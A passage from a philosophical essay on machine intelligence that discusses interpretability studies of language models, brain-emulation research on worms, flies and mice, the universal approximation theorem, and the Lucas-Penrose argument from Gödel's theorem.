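In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which looks for the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they calculated which pattern of internal activity makes the model more likely to produce that word, immediately or later, averaged over a thousand texts. They could then list the words whose patterns were present at a given point, including words that never appear in the answer. They use the name "J-space" for the part of the model's activity that a few of these patterns can describe.

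When a prompt mentions the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the word "spider" appears on this list, and the model answers 8. When the researchers replaced only the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the answer became 6. Across 50 questions that needed an unstated intermediate step, similar swaps changed the answer to match the new step 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, and 70 per cent in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate step worked only in earlier layers of the network than swapping the answer did, so the model seems to use the step before it has worked out the answer. This is evidence against the objection that the swaps might work only because the pattern for "ant" contains a trace of "6".

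The J-space accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the model's activity, but some tasks depend heavily on it. In one experiment, researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. Suppressing the J-space more broadly reduced performance on two-step questions to close to zero, but the model could still classify text and find answers stated in a passage almost as well as before.

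The 30 to 46 per cent of swaps that failed are still unexplained, and so is nearly everything outside the J-space. The readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network, and the basic method can detect only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary. Above all, finding "spider" between the question and the answer doesn't explain how the model gets from webs to spiders, or from spiders to eight. In Machamer, Darden and Craver's terms, this is a mechanism sketch with some of the stages filled in. Anthropic was studying its own models in both projects. Outsiders can't examine the inside of Claude in the same way, but they can try the methods on fully published models.

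### Removing transistors from a microprocessor

Brains are harder to investigate than networks, and some of the usual methods can mislead. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried standard neuroscience methods on a system that engineers already understood. They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers, running the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

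Neuroscientists often learn what a brain area does by studying what happens when it is damaged. Jonas and Kording applied this method to the chip by removing each of its 3,510 transistors in turn. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and removing any one of the rest stopped only one or two. A few were essential to *Donkey Kong* alone because they do simple logical operations that the other games happened not to need. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might mistake these for transistors specialized for *Donkey Kong*. Other transistors were most active at particular levels of screen brightness, though brightness has no special role in the chip's design. None of the methods revealed how the chip fetches instructions and carries them out.

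The chip has a mechanism, and its designers could explain it completely. The experiment is therefore evidence against relying on these methods, but not against the possibility of an explanation. Brains also differ from chips in ways that may help neuroscientists. For instance, large groups of neurons often do similar work, so damage to an area may be more informative than the loss of one transistor. Nanda and colleagues also removed parts, but they had already proposed a procedure that predicted which removals would matter, whereas Jonas and Kording's imaginary investigator has only a list of damage and its effects.

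### Several explanations for one behaviour

Even a successful test may not single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to do this, including:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

Both formulas always give the same result, but their intermediate steps differ. The researchers found 85 circuits, or subsets of the network, that could do the task perfectly by themselves. For each circuit, they found an average of 535.8 ways to interpret its neurons as logical operations that fitted the neurons' activity. They also started from two possible procedures and looked for neurons that might carry them out. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each procedure. More than one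 explanation remained even when they kept only the simplest.

This challenges the assumption that a circuit able to do a task must be how the network does it. Several circuits may each be sufficient while the whole network uses more than one, just as a person can live with either kidney but normally uses both. But this possibility doesn't fully explain away the result, because the matches for the two procedures had also passed tests in which the researchers changed the network's internal activity.

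"Exclusive or" may be too easy a task. It has only four possible combinations of inputs, so an investigator has little evidence for ruling out bad explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logical tasks at once, the number of explanations fell, but there was no clear further drop beyond four tasks. Larger networks had more explanations.

More recent research has found the same problem in ordinary language models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons and found that alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. Two accepted ways of switching neurons off gave completely different results for the same neurons. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that evidence about circuits does not hold up under reasonable changes to the method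 of analysis, and that the different circuits are not interchangeable in what they do.

How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to predict or control a model may not mind having two accounts that work equally well, just as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that make the same predictions. Someone who wants to know whether the model plans ahead needs to choose between the accounts, because one might include a plan and the other might not. In either case, the network still works by its physical parts, even if we can describe its workings in 500 ways.

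### Leibniz's mill

Some philosophers have doubted that any account of a mind's parts could be enough to explain it. In the *Monadology* (1714), Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz asks us to imagine a machine that thinks, feels and perceives, enlarged until we can walk into it as we would into a mill. Inside, we would find only parts pushing one another, and nothing to explain a perception. Leibniz concludes that perception must belong to a simple substance, one without parts.

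A visitor inside Nanda and colleagues' network would likewise see numbers being multiplied and added, but no unit that looks like a dial and nothing labelled "addition modulo 113". The network still adds, and we can explain how once we know how its parts work together. Leibniz designed a calculating machine, so he must have known that no single wheel in it does arithmetic. His visitor doesn't see the procedure because he looks only at Marr's level of physical parts.

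Leibniz's mill argument is stronger against mechanistic explanations of felt experience, because it's not obvious that an account of any procedure would explain what it is like to see red. But if "intelligence" means an ability to solve problems or learn, an account of how the parts produce that ability explains intelligence.

### Does a known mechanism rule out intelligence?

Alfredo Vannacci thinks that knowing a mechanism can count against intelligence. In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) replies to Chen and colleagues' argument that we should judge people and language models alike by their behaviour. He says that only the human mind is a black box. Because we don't fully know how it works, intelligence is our best explanation of what people do. But we know that language models work by statistically optimising their predictions of the next piece of text, and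 he thinks this explains their behaviour without any need for intelligence. In *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, a longer version in Italian, he adds that a model may be too complex to follow step by step but still not be mysterious in principle.

Vannacci is right that learning how a system works can change our opinion of it. We would stop calling a machine intelligent if we opened it and found Block's table. But "predicting the next piece of text" is too general a description to change our opinion in this way. It applies equally to Claude 3.5 Haiku and to a language model that can't add two-digit numbers, so it can't explain why only one of them can add. A model could predict "95" by remembering the sum, by carrying the one, or by combining an estimate of the sum with its last digit. Lindsey and colleagues had to look inside Claude 3.5 Haiku to find out which method it used.

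"Mechanism" could instead mean everything that happens in the model, including every connection. A complete account of it would explain all the model's behaviour, but a complete account of a brain would explain all of a person's behaviour too. Vannacci accepts that AGI is possible in principle, but says that establishing it would require behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully explain. Under this definition, no machine could meet that condition once we fully understood it, however capable it was, and neither could a person once neuroscientists fully understood the brain.

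Vannacci could answer that we formed the idea of intelligence by observing people, so a complete account of the brain would explain what intelligence is, not show that it was never there. Similarly, the discovery that water is H<sub>2</sub>O didn't show that water doesn't exist. Neuroscientists can already explain fairly well how a barn owl locates a mouse by sound. Nerve fibres delay the signals from the two ears by different amounts, and certain neurons respond most strongly when the signals arrive together. Nobody concludes from this that owls can't locate sounds. This answer is reasonable, but it implies that a known mechanism doesn't by itself count against intelligence, so Vannacci would have to show that the mechanism in a language model is the wrong kind.

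Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) had already criticised such dismissals, which they call "Justaism", in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*. To the claim that a language model is just a next-token predictor, they reply that people could be called "just next-child producers", because evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants. A simple goal can produce a complicated system, so a simple training goal doesn't imply a simple mind. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, since our ancestors' surroundings may have been richer than the text that models learn from. The comparison doesn't show that models think, and Hussain and colleagues don't claim that it does. They also note that next-token prediction is no longer the whole of most models' training.

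Some people also dismiss language models as just machines. Defining cognition as exclusively human would rule it out for machines, but Hussain and colleagues consider this definition needlessly restrictive. Researchers once reserved several mental abilities for humans and later found it useful to attribute them to other animals.

### Moving the standard after each success

People have often stopped treating a task as a sign of intelligence soon after a machine mastered it. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* gives the example of chess, which became less important in discussions of intelligence after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argues that we protect our sense of being special by reclassifying such tasks as merely mechanical.

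That is probably part of the explanation, but there can be good reasons to change a standard. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Hofstadter himself predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. Deep Blue proved this wrong. People who lowered their opinion of chess as a test had learned that a machine could win at it without general intelligence, and they could point out that Deep Blue couldn't learn another game.

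The objection that Deep Blue isn't intelligent because it only follows a program doesn't identify anything Deep Blue can't do. If following a mechanism disqualified a chess player from being intelligent, it would also disqualify Kasparov, assuming his brain is a mechanism. An inability to learn new games, by contrast, would be a shortcoming in either of them.

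## Why think that a machine could do what a brain does?

Even if the brain is a mechanism, it doesn't follow that another machine could do the same work. Some people argue that one could because it is possible to copy a brain, while others argue that engineers could produce intelligence without copying one.

### Simulating the brain's physics

The most general argument relies on physics. Landgrebe and Smith, who reject it, set it out roughly as follows:

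1. The brain is a finite physical system.
2. It changes over time according to physical laws.
3. By the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, a universal computer can simulate any such system as closely as we like.
4. So a universal computer could in principle simulate a brain.

The argument depends most on the third premise. The physicist David Deutsch, who proposed the principle, showed that an ordinary Turing machine can't strictly satisfy it for quantum systems, so his universal computer is a quantum computer. An ordinary computer can approximate the same results, but the computation required grows very quickly with the size of the system. Describing the joint quantum state of 300 particles, each with two basic states, can take 2<sup>300</sup> numbers, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

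Landgrebe and Smith raised three objections in October 2026. One is that the principle is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem. They are right, and if the brain breaks the principle, as Penrose believes it does, it could do things no computer can. But physicists can have good reasons to accept a principle they haven't proved, and Landgrebe and Smith don't identify any process in the brain that breaks this one.

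Their main objection is that we could not know enough to run the simulation. We would need the equations and the starting state for roughly 10<sup>26</sup> interacting particles, and for the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody can measure all that, and quantum mechanics prevents anyone from reading an unknown quantum state exactly from a single copy. If a simulation needed this much detail, it would be impossible in practice, whatever computers can do in principle.

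But a machine may not need to copy every detail of a brain to do what the brain does. Jonas and Kording's simulated microprocessor ran *Donkey Kong* although they modelled only its transistors and wiring, not the atoms in them. Engineers design chips so that the exact positions of atoms hardly matter. Brains weren't designed that way, but neurons work in warm, wet tissue where molecules constantly jostle one another, so a brain that depended on the exact position of every molecule would probably not work for long. This is a reason to think that most of the detail doesn't matter, but it doesn't show which details do.

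The computer scientist William Rapaport, reviewing the first edition of Landgrebe and Smith's book in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), points out that there is no generic brain to copy. Human intelligence covers a range, and a machine only has to fall within it. Landgrebe and Smith had argued that even an approximate model of a complex system must fail, because its errors grow exponentially. But if a tiny error led a simulated Kasparov to open with a different pawn, the simulation would fail to predict Kasparov's game and might still play like a grandmaster. The errors could also grow into something like a seizure, though, so an approximate model would have to be stable as well as roughly accurate.

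Landgrebe and Smith's remaining objection is that even an exact simulation of one brain would follow only one course of events and would not predict an open environment. But each of us also lives only one life and predicts the world imperfectly, and we still count as intelligent. If someone connected the simulated brain to a camera and a microphone, it could respond to events that the original never experienced, so it would be more than a recording.

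### Replacing neurons one at a time

A well-known thought experiment applies the same idea to neurons instead of particles:

1. An artificial part could do everything that a given neuron does to the cells around it.
2. If such a part took the neuron's place, the other cells would carry on as before, and so would the person's behaviour.
3. Surgeons could therefore replace every neuron in turn without changing the person's behaviour.
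4. So an artificial brain could do whatever a natural one does.

The argument depends mainly on the first premise, which is hard to establish because a neuron does much more than pass on electrical pulses. It strengthens and weakens its connections, responds to hormones and releases chemicals that reach cells it isn't connected to. The part would have to reproduce whichever of these functions affect behaviour. Errors too small to notice in one part could also add up across 86 billion parts.

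Cochlear implants do some of the work of damaged sensory cells in the inner ear. Many deaf people can follow speech with one, which shows that a brain can use an artificial part. But the implant supplies a much poorer signal than a healthy ear does, and the brain has to adapt to interpret it.

The argument also leaves open whether the artificial parts would be computers. To conclude that a computer could do what a brain does, we also need the premise that a computer can calculate everything relevant that a neuron does.

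Nothing so far implies that the artificial brain would have thoughts. According to functionalism, a mental state is whatever does a certain job. If that is right, parts that do the same jobs preserve the person's thoughts as well as the behaviour. Searle could answer that the person would gradually lose understanding during the operations while still talking sensibly. The person would never mention the loss, because mentioning it would be a change in behaviour. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, partly agrees with the functionalists. He holds that a system with the same internal computational structure as a brain would share the important features of its mind.

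### Chalmers's emulation argument

Chalmers also asks whether people could really make such a copy. His argument is:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If we emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So there will be AI before long, unless something stops us from using that capacity.

"AI" here means a system at least as intelligent as an average person, and "before long" means within centuries. A disaster could stop us from building it, or we might decide not to. Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a system of parts that interact according to laws. A machine in this sense need not be a computer, so he thinks Penrose's argument gives no reason to doubt that people could build an intelligent one.

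The third premise is true almost by definition, because Chalmers counts a simulation as an emulation only if it has enough internal detail to reproduce roughly how the brain behaves, and for this argument he measures intelligence by behaviour alone. The argument therefore depends mainly on the second premise. He supports it partly by claiming that we can simulate microphysical processes as closely as we like, a claim open to Landgrebe and Smith's objection about the missing starting state. He also argued, in 2010, that brain science kept advancing and showed no sign of a limit, which we can now check against the progress made since.

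### The worm

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) defines emulation more strictly than Chalmers does. A model is an emulation only if it produces the right outputs through the same internal causes as the brain, at some chosen level of detail. The report contrasts this with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The language model might imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make one up. An emulation would have the memory, or would report that it didn't.

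*Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 300 neurons, is the obvious animal to model first. Biologists published a map of its wiring in 1986 after 15 years of work. Forty years later, no model reproduces everything the worm does.

One of the best attempts, BAAIWorm, appeared in 2024. It models 136 of the worm's neurons in detail and connects them to a simulated body with 96 muscles, which crawls in a realistic zigzag towards an attractive chemical. The researchers checked only five of the model neurons against electrical recordings from real ones and estimated the settings of the others from neurons with similar functions.

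Another team trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict what the worms' neurons would do next. The predictions remained accurate for up to about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues estimated, from the rate at which more data reduced the errors, that predicting about two minutes ahead would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

A wiring map alone is not enough. When researchers stimulated neurons in the worm's head and watched how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs, the signals often took routes you wouldn't expect from the wiring. Neurons also influence one another through chemicals released outside their connections. Many of these are small proteins called neuropeptides, which none of the worm simulations include.

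But some of the wiring may not matter much. As many as 40 to 50 per cent of the connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, yet both live normally. A model might therefore behave like a worm without matching any particular worm's wiring.

The slow progress isn't strong evidence that emulation is impossible. For most of those forty years nobody could record many of the worm's neurons at once, and even now researchers typically record about half. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

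### The fruit fly

In 2024, scientists published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a working model with very simple neurons. In the model, incoming signals raise or lower a neuron's voltage, the voltage leaks back towards its resting level, and the neuron fires if the voltage passes a threshold. The team inferred from each neuron's likely chemical signals whether it excites or inhibits the neurons it connects to.

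Even this simple model correctly predicted how certain neurons take part in feeding and grooming. This success is good evidence that the wiring contains much of what those behaviours depend on.

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, claimed to have uploaded a fly. Its head of engineering is Shiu, who is also one of Zanichelli's co-authors. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body*, the company presented its work as a complete brain emulation connected to a virtual body. In its video, the fly walks towards food, stops to clean off virtual dust, then continues and eats.

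The company's later technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more cautious. The system repeats a cycle every 15 milliseconds:

1. Software converts events in the virtual world, such as a foot touching sugar, into activity in the matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model calculates how this activity spreads.
3. Software reads a few output neurons that stand for turning, walking speed, grooming and eating.
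4. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the body accordingly.

A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. Eon's simulated fly has almost no hunger, learning or hormones, and what it sees has little effect on what it does.

The walking is weak evidence about the brain model because trained controllers move the legs. Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, made this point with an experiment in which her team connected a simulated worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body. They trained a network to translate between the two by rewarding successful movement, and the fly walked. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga suggests that any random network connected to the body the way Eon's was might make it walk. Researchers could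 test this by scrambling the fly's wiring and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

Shiu told The Transmitter that the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly". Critics also noticed that it lacked a model of the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* reports that many fly neuroscientists had thought a real upload was probably decades away. Carboncopies, a group that works on brain emulation, responded by calling for agreed definitions and criteria for success. The feeding and grooming results are more convincing than the video because the brain model produced them before anyone gave it a body.

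### Mice and people

For larger brains, researchers have only small samples. The figures for maps and recordings below come from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Largest map showing individual connections | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 300 | Whole nervous system | About half |
| Young zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, corrections under way | About 80% of the brain |
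| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Whole brain | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | 70 million | A cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About a million |
| Human | 86 billion | A cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | Very small samples, in hospitals |

The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm map to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At that price, mapping all the neurons of a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. The images would fill more than two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes.

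Recording the brain's activity may remain an obstacle for longer than mapping its structure. Researchers can take as long as they like to slice and photograph a dead brain, but they have to record a living one while it works, and their instruments can reach only a limited number of cells without harming it. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore suggest studying worms, fish and flies to learn how to infer what neurons do from their structure, then applying this to maps of mammalian brains, though nobody knows yet whether that will work.

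### How much computing power a human brain would need

Computing power is the easiest requirement to estimate, though the estimates vary widely. A human brain has roughly 10<sup>14</sup> connections. If each passes on one signal per second, and a computer can handle each signal with one arithmetic operation, the computer would need to perform about 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. The estimate rises if the connections signal more often or if each signal takes more operations to handle.

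In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a study for the funder Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) compared four methods of estimation and consulted more than 30 experts. He thought it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second would be enough to do tasks as well as the brain does. Copying a brain might take more computing power than matching its performance, because another design might do the same tasks with less.

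Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain would take 300,000 to 4 million operations per second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron. If human neurons needed the same, simulating a human brain would take between about 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> and 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, and at least 1.3 million gigabytes of memory. The highest of these estimates is more than 3,000 times the lowest. Even the highest is for a simulation that divides each neuron into only five compartments, and one that included the chemistry inside the cell would need far more.

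A single advanced AI chip can carry out about 10<sup>15</sup> simple operations per second. Memory is a tighter limit, since holding the simulated brain would take about 4,500 chips with 288 gigabytes each. Researchers have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain on large clusters of chips, but these were tests of the hardware with simplified neurons. Their designers had no map of a human brain's connections to use, and more computing power would not provide one.

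### What evolution shows

Chalmers's other argument doesn't require anyone to copy a brain:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence by mechanical means, without a miracle.
2. If evolution did this, we can produce AI before long.
3. So there will be AI before long, unless something stops us.

The argument depends mainly on its second premise. Engineers can plan, which evolution can't, and they can select for intelligence directly instead of waiting for it to help an animal survive. But evolution had billions of years and a whole planet to work with. It also produced living cells, and when Chalmers wrote, nobody had built one from simple chemicals. So the fact that evolution has produced something doesn't guarantee that people can soon do the same.

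Evolution may also have produced intelligence only by extraordinary luck. Intelligent life might appear on one suitable planet in a thousand, or on only one in a trillion trillion. In a large enough universe it would appear somewhere either way, and anyone wondering about the odds would live on a planet where it had. We therefore may not be able to infer from our existence which figure is closer to the truth. Some philosophers argue that we should favour theories on which more observers exist, which would make the one-in-a-thousand figure more likely, but others reject this reasoning.

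Animals outside our own line of descent are better evidence than we are of how easily intelligence evolves. Octopuses solve problems, although our last common ancestor with them lived more than 500 million years ago and had a very simple nervous system at most. We would exist even if octopuses had never become intelligent, so their abilities suggest that this much intelligence can evolve without extraordinary luck. As far as we know, human-level intelligence evolved only once, and octopuses don't show how unlikely that last step was.

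If evolution produced intelligence by luck, that affects only how hard we should think intelligence is to produce. A single success still shows that physical parts can produce it. The argument gives less support to the claim that a computer could do so, because evolution made brains, not computers.

### The universal approximation theorem

In their book, Landgrebe and Smith maintain that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software. Developers of neural networks try to do without any model of the brain by training on examples. Some of their supporters argue as follows:

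1. Intelligent behaviour is a function, a rule that assigns an output to each input.
2. A large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function.
3. So a large enough neural network can behave intelligently.

The second premise is the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and another team, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved in 1989. It concerns networks of the form

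g(x) = C · σ(Ax + b)

Here x is a list of input numbers. The network multiplies them by the weights A, adds the numbers b, applies a fixed function σ to each result, and combines the results using the weights C. A later, more general version of the theorem covers every continuous σ that isn't a polynomial. For any continuous function f on a closed and bounded range of inputs, and any margin of error above zero, some choice of A, b and C keeps g(x) within that margin of f(x) over the whole range.

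If f(x) = x<sup>2</sup> for x between 0 and 1, and σ turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves others unchanged, ten units are enough to produce a chain of ten straight line segments that meets the curve at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The network's error is then at most 0.0025. With a hundred units, the largest error falls to 0.000025.

This network illustrates two limits of the theorem that Landgrebe and Smith point out. First, the network is accurate only within the chosen range. Beyond 1 it continues in a straight line, so for x = 10 it gives 18.1 instead of 100. Second, the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find suitable weights. We calculated this network's weights from a formula we already knew. If the only training examples were the eleven points where the lines meet the curve, a larger network could fit them all perfectly and still be badly wrong in between.

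The theorem also does not guarantee a network of practical size. Dividing one input into ten intervals took ten units, but dividing each of a hundred inputs in the same way produces 10<sup>100</sup> cells. Block's lookup table could likewise represent sensible behaviour, but it would be too large to build. Much smaller networks are enough when the function has regularities they can use.

Landgrebe and Smith add that the theorem assumes a fixed function, but that people don't always respond to the same situation in the same way. We could include a person's whole history in the input, so that different responses come from different inputs. But then almost no input would occur twice, which would make the function harder to learn from examples.

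The theorem therefore establishes that networks can represent a great deal. Whether they can learn it is a harder question that has to be answered by experiment. Nanda and colleagues' small network learned a general method of clock arithmetic from 30 per cent of the possible sums. Nobody could have deduced that from the theorem, which is equally consistent with a network that memorises those sums and gets the rest wrong.

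## Does Gödel's theorem show that a mind is not a machine?

The arguments for copying a brain assume that a computer could calculate everything that matters in the brain. In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas used Gödel's theorem to argue that it couldn't, because for any machine there is a truth of arithmetic that a person can recognise and the machine can't. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, if Lucas is right, people could not build, even in principle, a machine with the same cognitive abilities as humans. Most logicians reject the argument, though they disagree about where it goes wrong. Roger Penrose has tried to repair it.

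### A true sentence with no proof

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of proof so exact that a computer can check every step. It is consistent if nobody could use it to prove both a statement and its negation. In 1931 Gödel showed that every consistent formal system strong enough for basic arithmetic has a true sentence, G, that cannot be proved in the system.

G amounts to "I am not provable here". To express this as a statement about numbers, Gödel gave every formula a number. For example, let "0" have the code 1 and "=" the code 2. The formula 0 = 0 then has the codes 1, 2 and 1, which we can use as powers of the first three prime numbers:

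2<sup>1</sup> × 3<sup>2</sup> × 5<sup>1</sup> = 90

Anyone who factorises 90 gets the formula back. Whole proofs can have numbers too, so a computer can find out by calculation whether one number encodes a proof of the formula that another number encodes. Gödel constructed G so that it is true exactly when no number encodes a proof of G. He could then reason as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof of G in the system.
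2. Then some number encodes that proof. A routine calculation within the system would confirm this, and so would prove that G is false.
3. The system would then contain proofs of both G and its negation, so it would be inconsistent.
4. So if the system is consistent, it contains no proof of G.
5. That is exactly what makes G true. So if the system is consistent, G is true.

This reasoning proves only "if the system is consistent, then G". It is also simple enough to carry out inside the system. If the system also contained a proof of its own consistency, one more step would give a proof of G. So no consistent system of this kind contains a proof of its own consistency, which is Gödel's second theorem.

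### Lucas's argument

Lucas applied the theorem to minds in these steps:

1. Suppose that some machine can do everything a human mind can do.
2. A machine has only a definite number of types of operation and built-in assumptions. We can write these down as the rules and axioms of a formal system, and the machine can produce a statement as true only if the system contains a proof of it.
3. If the machine is consistent, it therefore can't produce its own G as true.
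4. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.
5. So the person can do something that the machine can't, which contradicts the supposition.

Letting the machine choose at random doesn't help, because it can choose only among steps that its rules allow. Engineers could add G to the machine as a new axiom, but the improved machine would have a new G of its own. They could program it to keep adding these sentences forever, but it would do so by a rule, so Gödel's method would also apply to the enlarged system. Lucas concluded that "the mind always has the last word".

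Hofstadter doubted this in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. As the additions pile up, the contents of the latest system become harder to describe, and no single rule covers all the descriptions. A person needs new ideas to keep going, and Gödel's theorem doesn't guarantee that people will always have them.

Lucas's argument needs a step at which the person sees that G is true. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas (2003) looked back on his paper and acknowledged that a related theorem of Turing's is easier to prove and applies directly to machines, but said that Gödel's also let him raise the question of truth. Most critics concentrate on this step. The person can prove only "if the machine is consistent, then G", and the machine can prove that too. To drop the "if", the person has to know that the machine is consistent.

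Lucas admitted that there is no absolute proof that a machine is consistent, and that we can only examine it and see whether it appears so. Experts can get this wrong. Church published a system of logic in the early 1930s, and in 1935 two of his own students, Stephen Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser, proved that it was inconsistent. Someone who had "seen" that its Gödel sentence G was true would have been relying on the false belief that the system was consistent.

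### Mistakes, inconsistency and self-knowledge

Turing had already considered the objection in 1950. He replied that people often give wrong answers themselves, and that each victory would be over one machine, not all machines. Lucas answered that he only needed to show that minds and machines are different, and could do so by beating whichever single machine his opponent chose. This answers Turing's second point but not the one about mistakes, because Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent systems and so places no limit on a machine that sometimes contradicts itself.

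The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. Lucas objected that in ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction, whereas people won't assert just anything, and they withdraw a claim when they notice that they have contradicted themselves. He thought our inconsistencies were like a machine's occasional malfunctions, and that Gödel's theorem would still apply to a machine that corrected its mistakes.

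That last claim is wrong for some machines. One such machine starts with the assumption that every program will run for ever. It runs all the programs side by side, and when one stops, it withdraws the assumption about that program. G is equivalent to the claim that a search for a proof of G will never end, so the machine accepts G from the start. If the system is consistent, the machine never withdraws G. Putnam studied such trial-and-error machines in the 1960s. Gödel's method requires a program that lists statements and never takes any back, and there may be no such program for the statements that a self-correcting machine eventually keeps. The machine cannot determine at any given time whether it has finished correcting itself, but Lucas said much the same of mathematicians.

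In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf drew a more modest conclusion from Lucas's reasoning. To construct my own G, I would need to know my program, and to know that G is true, I would need to know that the program is consistent. Perhaps I am a machine and can't know both. Gödel's theorem would then limit how well I can understand myself, but it wouldn't show that I am not a machine.

There are also true sentences that a particular person cannot consistently assert. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley gave the example "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself, while everyone else can see that it is true. Nobody would conclude from this that everyone else can reason in a way that Lucas can't.

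### Gödel's own conclusion

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel claimed less than Lucas did. He argued that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are mathematical problems that people can never solve, or both.

To see why, suppose a machine could produce every arithmetical truth that people could ever prove, and nothing false. Its G would be true, but the machine could not produce it, so people could never prove it. Nobody could correctly disprove it either. If no such machine could exist, human mathematical ability surpasses every machine.

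Gödel favoured the view that minds surpass machines because he hoped there were no absolutely unsolvable problems, but he did not think his theorem had proved this view. The "human mind" in his disjunction is highly idealised. It has unlimited time and eventually corrects all its mistakes, but all the mathematicians who will ever live will probably prove only a finite number of theorems, which a machine could store in a list. The disjunction therefore concerns what people could do in principle, and someone who accepts that minds surpass machines in Gödel's sense could still expect a machine to outperform every actual mathematician.

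### Penrose's second attempt

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose looked for an argument that doesn't require anyone to inspect a machine and judge it consistent. In simplified form, a mathematician reasons:

1. Suppose that I am F, meaning that a formal system F contains exactly the mathematical conclusions that I could reach with complete certainty.
2. I know that such conclusions of mine are true. So if I am F, everything provable in F is true.
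3. Let F′ be F with the extra assumption that I am F. On my supposition, everything provable in F′ is also true.
4. So, on this supposition, I can be certain that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
5. I reached this conclusion by reasoning from the assumption that I am F, so F′ should contain a proof of it.
6. But F′ can't contain a proof of its own Gödel sentence if everything provable in it is true. So I am not F.

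This improves on Lucas's argument because the mathematician relies on confidence in her own reasoning, not on a check of somebody else's machine. Chalmers replied in 1995 that this confidence itself leads to a contradiction. Consider the sentence "I am not certain of this sentence". Suppose I know that whatever I am certain of is true. If I were certain of the sentence, it would be true, so I would not be certain of it. Therefore I am not certain of it. But this is the sentence itself, so I have just proved it and am now certain of it. The contradiction arises without any assumption that I am a computer. Chalmers therefore concluded that we can't be certain that everything we are certain of is true.

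Penrose answered that he needed this confidence only for a narrow class of statements, those claiming that a particular computation never ends. That may avoid the contradiction, because "I am not certain of this sentence" belongs to that class only if a computation can reproduce my certainty, which Penrose denies. But a critic can still doubt that mathematicians are infallible even about these statements. Without that premise, Penrose's argument leaves a choice like Benacerraf's: either we are not machines, or we can't be certain that our own reasoning is sound.

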